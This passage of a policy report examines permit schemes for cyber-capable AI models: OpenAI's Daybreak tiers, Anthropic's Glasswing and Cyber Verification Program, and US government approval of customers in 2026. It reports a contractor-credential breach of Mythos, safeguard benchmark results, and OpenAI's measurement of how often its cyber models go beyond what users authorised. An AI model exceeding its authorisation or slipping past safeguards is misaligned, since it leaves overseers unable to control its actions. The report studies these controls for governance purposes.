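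GPT-5.6-Cyber was also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits, though worse on a test that combined finding flaws with reporting them. GPT-6 Cyber, which followed on 5 November, beats the general model GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). A Red permit can now give its holder a more capable model as well as fewer blocks.

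### How an individual applies

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and be in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. Before OpenAI will verify their identity, they must turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that requires two secure ways of signing in. At least one must be a physical security key certified under the FIDO2 standard, with a secret that nobody can copy off the device. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet this requirement. OpenAI then verifies the applicant's identity and reviews the application.

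With the key requirement, a stolen password is no longer enough to use an individual's permit. OpenAI first planned to require keys from 1 September 2026, but its later help page gave existing holders until 1 October.

OpenAI warns that holders can lose the permit if they turn off the security setting or no longer have a qualifying key on the account. To get it back, they must fix the problem, verify their identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of success. Support staff can't override a failed verification or describe the checks behind it. The process is hard on people who did nothing wrong. OpenAI admitted that a technical fault in its verification process had led it to remove access from some individual Blue accounts. It apologised, but told the affected users to reapply under the current requirements.

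### How an organisation applies

Any employee of a business can start the application, but an administrator must approve and submit it. One application covers both the API and the company's ChatGPT workspace, which includes Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Government bodies use a separate form.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona next emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check, the corporate version of a know-your-customer check. OpenAI then does its own eligibility and suitability checks and decides whether to approve the organisation for Blue, Red or both. Buying other OpenAI services doesn't guarantee approval, and customers who use the models through Amazon's cloud service still need OpenAI's permission.

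After approval, someone still has to turn the access on. In a ChatGPT workspace, the owner enables it for chosen employees or groups. Those who use Codex must then switch on Daybreak themselves before making a request. For the API, an owner of the organisation's account enables access for a particular project, a separate area with its own credentials. The account's default project isn't eligible, and a project's manager can't change the setting. These steps are fiddly, but they prevent access approved for a security team from extending to the whole company.

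Red also requires the organisation to enforce single sign-on, which sends every employee through one company-controlled login. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval, and by default its API accepts requests only from network addresses that the organisation has registered. A permit doesn't include zero data retention, and a project that has zero data retention will generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

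OpenAI suggests that users test their setup by asking the model for an exploit of the React flaw it used in its May demonstration. A refusal may mean that the user has chosen the wrong project or model, or that the request goes beyond what the permit allows.

### What each tier unlocks

By late November 2026, the tiers differed mainly in which models they covered:

| Model | No permit | Blue | Red |
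|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except within an organisation that has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
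| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

GPT-5.5-Cyber remains open only to customers who already had it, and OpenAI will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027.

An independent researcher with a Blue permit still faces the ordinary safeguards on OpenAI's newest general models. OpenAI says it is working to make Astra refuse Blue permit holders less often, but for now the researcher has to choose between the latest model and an older or less powerful one that refuses less.

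In both tiers, filters can still block a request that looks dangerous or ambiguous, and the model can still decline it. Holders may only work on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test, and they may not share or resell their access. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy also forbids compromising a system without authorisation or going beyond the authorisation given, so a tester with permission to examine a company's website can't move on to its payroll system.

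### Serving customers

An ordinary Daybreak permit doesn't allow its holder to use Daybreak to serve customers. This rule applied in June 2026 and still did in late November. In June, OpenAI required companies to separate Daybreak from customer work by using an account reserved for internal security. A company can now generally keep its existing account and confine Daybreak to an internal project.

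"Internal" here covers only the work of the holder's own team. It excludes security services offered to outsiders and product features that pass on customers' requests. OpenAI lets holders test systems that belong to someone else if they have explicit permission, which describes most paid penetration testing, but consultancies that sell such tests appear to need a different kind of approval.

That approval comes through the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program. When OpenAI launched it in June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that security vendors in the programme could use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in products and services for their customers. In August OpenAI extended the arrangement to Blue and Red. Partners include Accenture, CrowdStrike and NCC Group. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the partner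 keeps control of the model while the customer benefits from its work. The two agree on what to test, and safeguards can include logging and human oversight.

Power companies would get differential access in much the same way, through their security vendors. The partner would have to do much of the checking that each customer owns the systems it wants tested. Joining also takes longer than the process for an ordinary permit might suggest. A firm that fills in the form in OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner* only registers its interest in a future phase and is not promised a place.

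### Broad or narrow vetting

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI appeared to favour much wider access than Anthropic did. In April, Gold reported in CNN's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI was opening its programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Anthropic was releasing Mythos through the tightly controlled Project Glasswing, and argued that a slower rollout would help contain an arms race with hackers. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN that the company shouldn't be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" or reserve them for the largest firms.

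The disagreement is about whether it is worse to deny many defenders a useful tool through narrow vetting or to raise the chance that a criminal gets access through broad vetting. Baker's case is persuasive for models that are only somewhat better than what attackers already have, but it weakens as the gap grows. Her objection to OpenAI as sole judge is also hard to reconcile with a scheme in which OpenAI makes every decision and needn't explain its refusals.

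The contrast with Anthropic was only partial. OpenAI had announced that it would limit GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers, and Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) compared this to Anthropic's treatment of Mythos a week earlier. In its April statement, OpenAI also said that permissive cyber models would need tighter controls than general ones.

OpenAI became more restrictive in the autumn. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above "High", because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the public would get Astra, but only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features. OpenAI acknowledged that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work. The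 safeguards might also interrupt tasks unrelated to security.

OpenAI also narrowed access for individuals. In August it described Red as open to approved individuals and organisations. By late November only organisations could apply, though some individuals kept access as an exception. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but it is consistent with the prediction in the differential access framework that independent researchers would lose access early. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reported complaints from some researchers that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

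OpenAI's practice has thus moved closer to Anthropic's for the most dangerous models, though it still vets many individuals for access to older ones. It has tried to offset the cost for poorer defenders with a $1 billion programme that subsidises access for government agencies and essential services, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

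### Published results

The Vanguard USA reported in November that, according to OpenAI, "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an exact number, or any count of applications, refusals, revoked permits or cases of misuse by permit holders, so outsiders can't tell how strict the vetting is or whether it turns away small organisations more often than large ones.

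There are many more figures on what the models can do. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. The model also helped them develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), 588 of which were previously unknown. OpenAI's own staff obtained these results, so they don't show what the permit scheme has achieved. An outside firm's experience is more relevant. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. But SpecterOps is an OpenAI partner, and OpenAI chose the quotation for its announcement.

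OpenAI has also measured how often its models go beyond what an honest user has authorised, a risk that vetting users can't remove. In tests without the safety instructions that accompany the released product, GPT-5.6 Cyber did this 5.51 per cent of the time, compared with 0.07 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber.

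## Anthropic: Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

OpenAI took applications from individuals on the day its cyber programme opened, whereas Anthropic began with a few dozen organisations it had chosen. Security teams waited half a year before they could apply in the ordinary way for Anthropic's most capable model. In the meantime, Anthropic ran two schemes. Project Glasswing gave chosen organisations access to the Claude Mythos models, while the Cyber Verification Program let vetted professionals such as Helton use less capable models with fewer blocks. In October 2026 Anthropic merged the two schemes into one programme with three tiers.

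### Access by invitation

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, together with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Mythos had already found thousands of serious software flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software access to the model to scan their own systems and open-source code.

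Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The current version, Mythos 5.2, starts at about a third of those rates, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Open-source maintainers could ask for access through a separate programme, but most other organisations had no application form. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that they spent two months lobbying Anthropic instead. Lobbying favours organisations with contacts at the company, which a small hospital is unlikely to have.

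Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objected that a private company had made the whole decision alone, and that no government could have stopped it from releasing Mythos to everybody. The first claim fairly described how Glasswing began, and Anthropic itself suggested that an independent body might be a better home for such projects in the medium term. The second soon looked doubtful, because US export controls in June made Anthropic temporarily withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

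On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This estimate puts a rough number on something close to what the differential access framework calls criticality.

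Each newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. The announcement didn't list these requirements, but the tier that Glasswing members joined in October requires company-controlled devices, background checks and strong login protection, among other things. Such conditions are sensible for a model that people may try to steal, but they can exclude poorly secured operators, as the framework's baseline conditions can.

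Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, and it could not have reached the rest by choosing members one at a time.

### The breach through a contractor

On 21 April, two weeks after the launch, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day Anthropic announced it. One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to gain access. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. The group had used the model regularly, though reportedly not for cybersecurity.

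Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It had found no sign that its own systems were affected, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

Jeff Brown, a security expert quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), found the episode almost disappointing and called it "supply chain 101 wearing an AI costume". The group reportedly combined a contractor's access with a good guess about where Anthropic had put Mythos, helped by details from an earlier data breach at another company, and needed no clever trick against the model.

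Choosing Glasswing partners more carefully would not have prevented this problem, because the contractor was part of Anthropic's own supply chain. Better identity checks at sign-up might not have helped either, since the contractor's employee was presumably a real person with a legitimate job and would have passed. Stopping someone from lending a login requires controls on each session, such as a physical security key or a rule that only the employer's devices can connect. Even these may fail if the insider is willing to use the model on friends' behalf.

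Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt's warning about thieves therefore applies to a provider's contractors as well as its permit holders, since contractors may have access without applying for a permit.

### 129,000 flaws and far fewer repairs

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total have a critical or high severity rating so far.

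The partners' figure comes from a survey with only 33 reports. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the organisations classified their findings differently, so one firm's "high" may be another's "moderate". More than half of the organisations did not say how many flaws they had patched, often because repairs were still under way.

Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater. Glasswing had roughly 200 members, so 33 reports would cover about a sixth of them. A fivefold estimate seems to assume that the others did nearly as well, which could be true, but organisations with strong results have more reason to answer a survey. The larger number is a guess, but 129,000 is a reasonable minimum if the partners verified their findings properly.

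The survey also does not establish how many of these flaws the partners would have found anyway. The best evidence is anecdotal. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen told Anthropic that one analyst with Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems, made up of 138 code repositories, in 12 days. Booz Allen said a review of that size used to take a larger team several months.

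Repairs have been much slower. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports just over 9,300 patches released by early October, or about 7 for every 100 flaws. The true share is probably higher, since most partners gave no patch count.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, was harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Garrity examined Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software, which by 2 November listed 37,966 findings but only 217 fixes. Most of those findings were not yet public, and Anthropic had checked only a fraction of them by hand, so a fairer comparison uses only the 7,349 findings whose details Anthropic had published. Of these, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were mistakes or otherwise withdrawn. Maintainers had fixed only about 4 per cent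 of the remaining 5,276.

Some of the reports are also poor, but a volunteer still has to read them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34 and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but low-severity ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

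However, Garrity's figures are weak evidence about the permit scheme itself. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own product and quietly patches it, the record doesn't change. A permit should help most in such cases, because the same organisation holds the permit, owns the code and employs people to fix it.

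Anthropic conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. The company introduced a programme that sends engineers as well as models to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport (Anthropic, 2026). Ee and Kraprayoon had called for a very similar programme.

### Three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants. The company's public models block most cyber work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), but anyone can still use them to review code, look for flaws in their own source code, patch known problems and sort through security alerts. Permits are for people who need to do more, such as analyse malicious software or prove that a flaw is exploitable.

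Every tier includes Mythos, whereas at OpenAI the tier largely determines which models a holder can use with fewer refusals. Mythos 5.2 is also the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which the public can use with stronger safeguards. A holder is therefore getting the removal of certain blocks, and the tier determines which ones. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the rules as of early December:

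| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, building detection tools, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration tests and simulated attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Intended holders | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, bug hunters | Testing firms, in-house and government red teams | Teams that test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
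| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main security controls | Multi-factor authentication, new API keys at least weekly | Phishing-resistant authentication, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
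| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Defense Access is far broader than Glasswing was. Interact Software, which makes intranets for companies, announced in October that its security team had joined this tier. An attack on its software would be very unlikely to endanger 100 million people. The firm tests its platform in its own environments without customer data, according to *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026).

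Few organisations need Specialized Access. A company doesn't qualify just by running a power grid, because most of its security staff work to keep intruders out, and Defense Access covers that work. Existing Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access without a new review for the models they already used.

Individuals get more from Defense Access than from OpenAI's Blue permit, which doesn't reduce refusals on the newest models. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable cyber model, with some blocks removed.

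### Prohibited uses

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. Anthropic also prohibits any request with a stated malicious intent, though few criminals will state one. Within Red Team Access, Anthropic's safeguards can still block ransomware deployment and tests of high-risk safety systems as they happen.

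Anthropic can fairly easily block a request to deploy ransomware if the user describes it as such. Misuse is harder to block when a user with permission to write exploits uses one elsewhere, for example to extort money, because the extortion may not appear in the user's requests to the model. The prohibitions then work mainly as contract terms, backed by the data retention that Anthropic still normally requires.

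The permit also applies only to computer security. A penetration tester who holds one gets no additional help with biology, for which Anthropic has separate safeguards and a separate programme.

### What applicants have to prove

Defense Access requires the least evidence. An individual needs a physical government ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the terms.

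A Red Team applicant has to show that attacking systems is its legitimate business. An established testing firm needs only one credential in its own name:

- a recent credit for finding a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities
- authority to assign CVE numbers
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams
- a testing accreditation such as CREST

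A smaller firm with none of these must provide more documentation. It must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its testing services, and at least two of its testers must hold certificates in offensive security. It also needs a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

In-house teams must prove that their employer takes security seriously, for example with a current certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a paid bug bounty programme that has run for a year. They must give the team's name, leader and estimated size, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. They must also demonstrate their skill with certificates, public work or a redacted report. Government teams face similar requirements but don't have to prove they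 have a wider security programme.

An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it has permission to test the relevant critical systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews every application together with the US government.

These rules give applicants a much better idea of their chances than OpenAI's list of factors does, although Anthropic warns that meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. An accreditation would be harder to fake than a job title, and Anthropic prefers evidence it can check itself, such as an entry in a public registry. It usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

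Most of this evidence shows that an applicant is competent, but not that it is honest. A CVE credit shows that someone at the firm found and reported a flaw, which a capable criminal could do once to get the permit. Background checks address honesty more directly, but the applicant runs them itself and attests that it has done so.

Anthropic can enforce some of the other controls through its software. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use the model, so anyone who steals one can use the model. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows only keys that expire within seven days, and after that it will allow none. Red Team and Specialized holders who use Anthropic's developer console must already have keys switched off. If similar rules had applied to every contractor in April, a borrowed login would have been less useful, though the reports don't establish whether the rules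 would have stopped the group.

The console also counts users against each organisation's seat limit, and every administrator takes up a seat. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the permit's privileges until it is back within the limit. Holders of the two higher tiers can add only people from the team they named in their application.

According to unwire.hk, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available in December through Amazon's cloud for US government work, where public-sector security teams must pass the Cyber Verification Program and meet additional eligibility requirements.

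### Serving customers

An ordinary permit covers work on the holder's own code, products and infrastructure, as well as independent bug bounty research by individuals. A consultancy needs a second approval to test a client's systems, as does a company that wants to build the model into something it sells.

Anthropic decides these cases by how much access the customer has to the model. It accepts applications for managed services, in which the consultancy's staff operate the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished work. It aims to decide on these within about a week. It also accepts applications for defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet approve products that let customers write their own prompts.

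Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when a person can steer the model directly. A customer who receives a suggested patch can't ask the model to turn the flaw into an exploit. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, works this way. A company can have Mythos scan its code and receive a list of flaws and fixes without a permit to use Mythos for anything else.

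A product like this would suit a small hospital better than a permit would. But its designer has to anticipate what the hospital will need, and an unusual attack may require the hospital to ask a question nobody planned for.

A company must apply separately for each service or product, with a company officer's approval. If it serves customers without permission, Anthropic can remove it from the programme. Keeping internal and customer work separate is easier in the developer console, where a company can confine its permit to an internal workspace. On a Team plan the permit covers every user, so the company has to keep customer work out of the account.

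### Refusals, appeals and withdrawal

Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* rules (2026), the company may reject an organisation if it cannot confirm the applicant's identity or if the applicant's main business is not cyber defence. Anthropic also considers the laws where the organisation operates and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious with firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police, because those customers might use the capabilities for purposes other than cyber defence.

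These are sensible risks to consider, but an honest applicant can do little about some of them. For example, a testing firm that trains its staff and buys security keys is still subject to its country's laws.

A rejected applicant keeps any lower tier it has obtained and can reapply after seven days. Anthropic recommends reapplying especially if the applicant has stronger evidence to offer. Reapplying is quick, and probably the best remedy for somebody who used the wrong account or forgot a certificate.

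It is less useful to someone who thinks Anthropic misjudged good evidence. In July, applicants could still appeal. Anthropic said in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake, and invited them to submit a form. The current rules mention no appeal against a rejection, though Anthropic has forms for related problems. The approval letter that Fintable posted in September linked to one for permit holders whose legitimate requests were still blocked, and others are for people who can't pass the identity check or who think Anthropic wrongly banned their account.

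Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw a permit "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. That condition, which the October version didn't include, gives holders some protection. But Anthropic decides what counts as a violation, and the rules don't guarantee advance notice or a hearing. Anthropic needs to be able to withdraw a permit quickly when someone may be attacking a hospital. A testing firm that has built its business around the model would still want a way to contest a mistake afterwards.

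### Do the tiers work?

Anthropic tested its safeguards on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security firm Irregular that measures whether a model can plan and carry out an operation with several stages. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, older tests set isolated tasks, which miss the uncertainty of a real attack and the way each step depends on others.

Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten challenges five times at each level of access, for 50 runs per level. Without a permit, the safeguards blocked every run at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 runs at some point, and the model completed the other four. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

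That is a success rate of 68 per cent, almost the same as the 67.6 per cent that ETV Bharat reports for the model without safeguards. The 16 failures under Red Team Access therefore reflect the limits of the model's abilities rather than its safeguards.

The results are good evidence that the safeguards separate ordinary users, defenders and red teams on this kind of task. They are weaker evidence about the top tiers, because Red Team Access already lets the model work without restriction on these challenges, so Specialized Access adds nothing there. The results also don't measure how often Defense Access interrupts work it is supposed to permit. Anthropic warns access holders in every tier to expect some mistaken blocks.

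Four successes in 50 is a low rate, but an attacker can try more than five times. With only ten challenges, it is also hard to tell whether Defense Access lets through a small share of attacks in general or one particular type.

ETV Bharat reports that the results make Anthropic confident it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. That conclusion depends on the people given access being defenders, which the test did not check. A criminal who obtained Red Team Access using someone else's identity would also have faced no blocks on these tasks. Testing the vetting would require sending Anthropic applications from invented firms, with forged references and a plausible website, and counting how many it approved.

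## US government approval of customers in 2026

From 26 June to 9 July 2026, companies needed US government approval to use OpenAI's newest model. No statute required this, and officials had published no form for customers. They improvised the arrangement within a month of an executive order that expressly did not authorise any licensing of AI models.

### A voluntary framework

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under the framework, a provider could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30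 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would work with officials to choose those partners.

Early access was meant to strengthen critical infrastructure, so trusted partners seem similar to the keystone defenders of the differential access framework. But the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or set out how an organisation can become one. A separate passage directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order was evidently meant to help small defenders too, though not necessarily as trusted partners.

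The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed compulsory licensing without authority from a statute, and the order didn't invoke one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the opposite concern, that a major provider might decline to take part.

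### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). It switched both models off for everybody that evening.

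Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An address or a payment card doesn't establish it. Even a foreign passport wouldn't have shown that a user counted as foreign under the export rules, because those rules exempt lawful permanent residents of the US. A business account may serve hundreds of employees of different nationalities, and an API request may come from a program rather than a person. A provider that had already verified every user could perhaps have kept some of them connected, but Anthropic had not done so and risked breaking the law if it guessed wrong.

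Rozenshtein pointed out that the rule could also have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from accessing the models whose problems they needed to fix.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that officials had wanted Americans to lose access to Fable too, and knew that a nationality rule would achieve this. An official had told Axios that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, which is consistent with this argument but doesn't prove it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the episode, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, recommends that providers and their customers consider whether they need internal controls to establish users' nationality.

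### How export law reached a hosted model

Export controls mostly concern things that leave the country, such as advanced chips, but they also cover "technology", which includes the information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If an American firm releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the US, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export".

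The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter, without first publishing a rule. According to Just Security, it has used these "is-informed" letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The one sent to Anthropic required the company to obtain a licence before giving foreigners access to the models, though on paper it didn't ban such access.

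Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. One of the rules it cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the letter applied to all foreign nationals and didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. This statute seems closer to the government's actual concern, but the government would still have to show that access to a model is an export.

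Applying export rules to the use of Fable is harder than it looks, because users receive only answers to their prompts, while the weights and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and in 2016 it said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. It could reply that foreign firms can train a rival model on Fable's answers, a technique known as distillation, so access eventually gives the technology away. The Harvard essay counters that an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule on deemed exports doesn't cover finished programs. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should make a model controlled technology when it doesn't do so for a program.

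Another theory treats some of the model's answers as controlled technology. Instructions for building a hacking tool might qualify, and a user clearly receives those. Rozenshtein thought this theory was arguable, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to stop such answers, which the two sides disputed. He also noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. The bill would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such access.

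Rozenshtein judged the legal basis plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. The second judgement is better informed, because Rozenshtein was writing the day before the letter became public. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, only eight days before Fable came back.

### Approved customers

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI released the model the next day to around 20 companies, which it didn't name, and expected to add more the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

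In its public statement, OpenAI described the group as trusted partners whose participation it had shared with the government, which could mean that officials had only seen a list. According to Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman was more direct in a memo to employees, writing that the government was approving access "customer by customer". This was effectively a permit for early access, though an unusual one, because the prospective holder had no formal role in obtaining it.

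Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Restoring Mythos 5 first follows the usual logic of a permit, because officials knew who would be using it, whereas anyone could have signed up for Fable 5.

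Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would remain available only to approved US organisations. The Atlantic Council objected that Anthropic and the government had negotiated these terms in private, which left the next company with no clear guidance.

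GPT-5.6 followed a week later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared it for wide release after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions. The model became publicly available on 9 July.

### The list nobody could read

The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had reviewed a draft, and that officials later explained to those three and Meta how the final version works. The framework would exclude models that anyone can download. Because it was unpublished, a bank or power company that hoped to become a trusted partner had to rely on press reports.

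By September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* was describing membership of the trusted-partner programme as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. In mid-October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had access to the document, and whether it prevented providers from sharing models with other governments. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

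Officials have a reasonable argument for keeping some of this classified. Publishing a test of hacking ability could reveal to adversaries what the NSA considers dangerous, or let a provider train its model to score just below the threshold. But this argument hardly applies to the qualifications of a trusted partner. Anthropic publishes the credentials it wants from a penetration-testing firm, and these don't include information on how to attack a power station.

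### What an ordinary permit would have had

Officials who issue permits in other fields usually tell applicants what they must show, and give those they refuse some way to object. Most of that was missing in June:

| | Ordinary permit | Directive of 12 June | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes | None beyond nationality | None |
| Application | By the person who wants access | Anthropic, not the user, would have needed the licence | No public route for customers |
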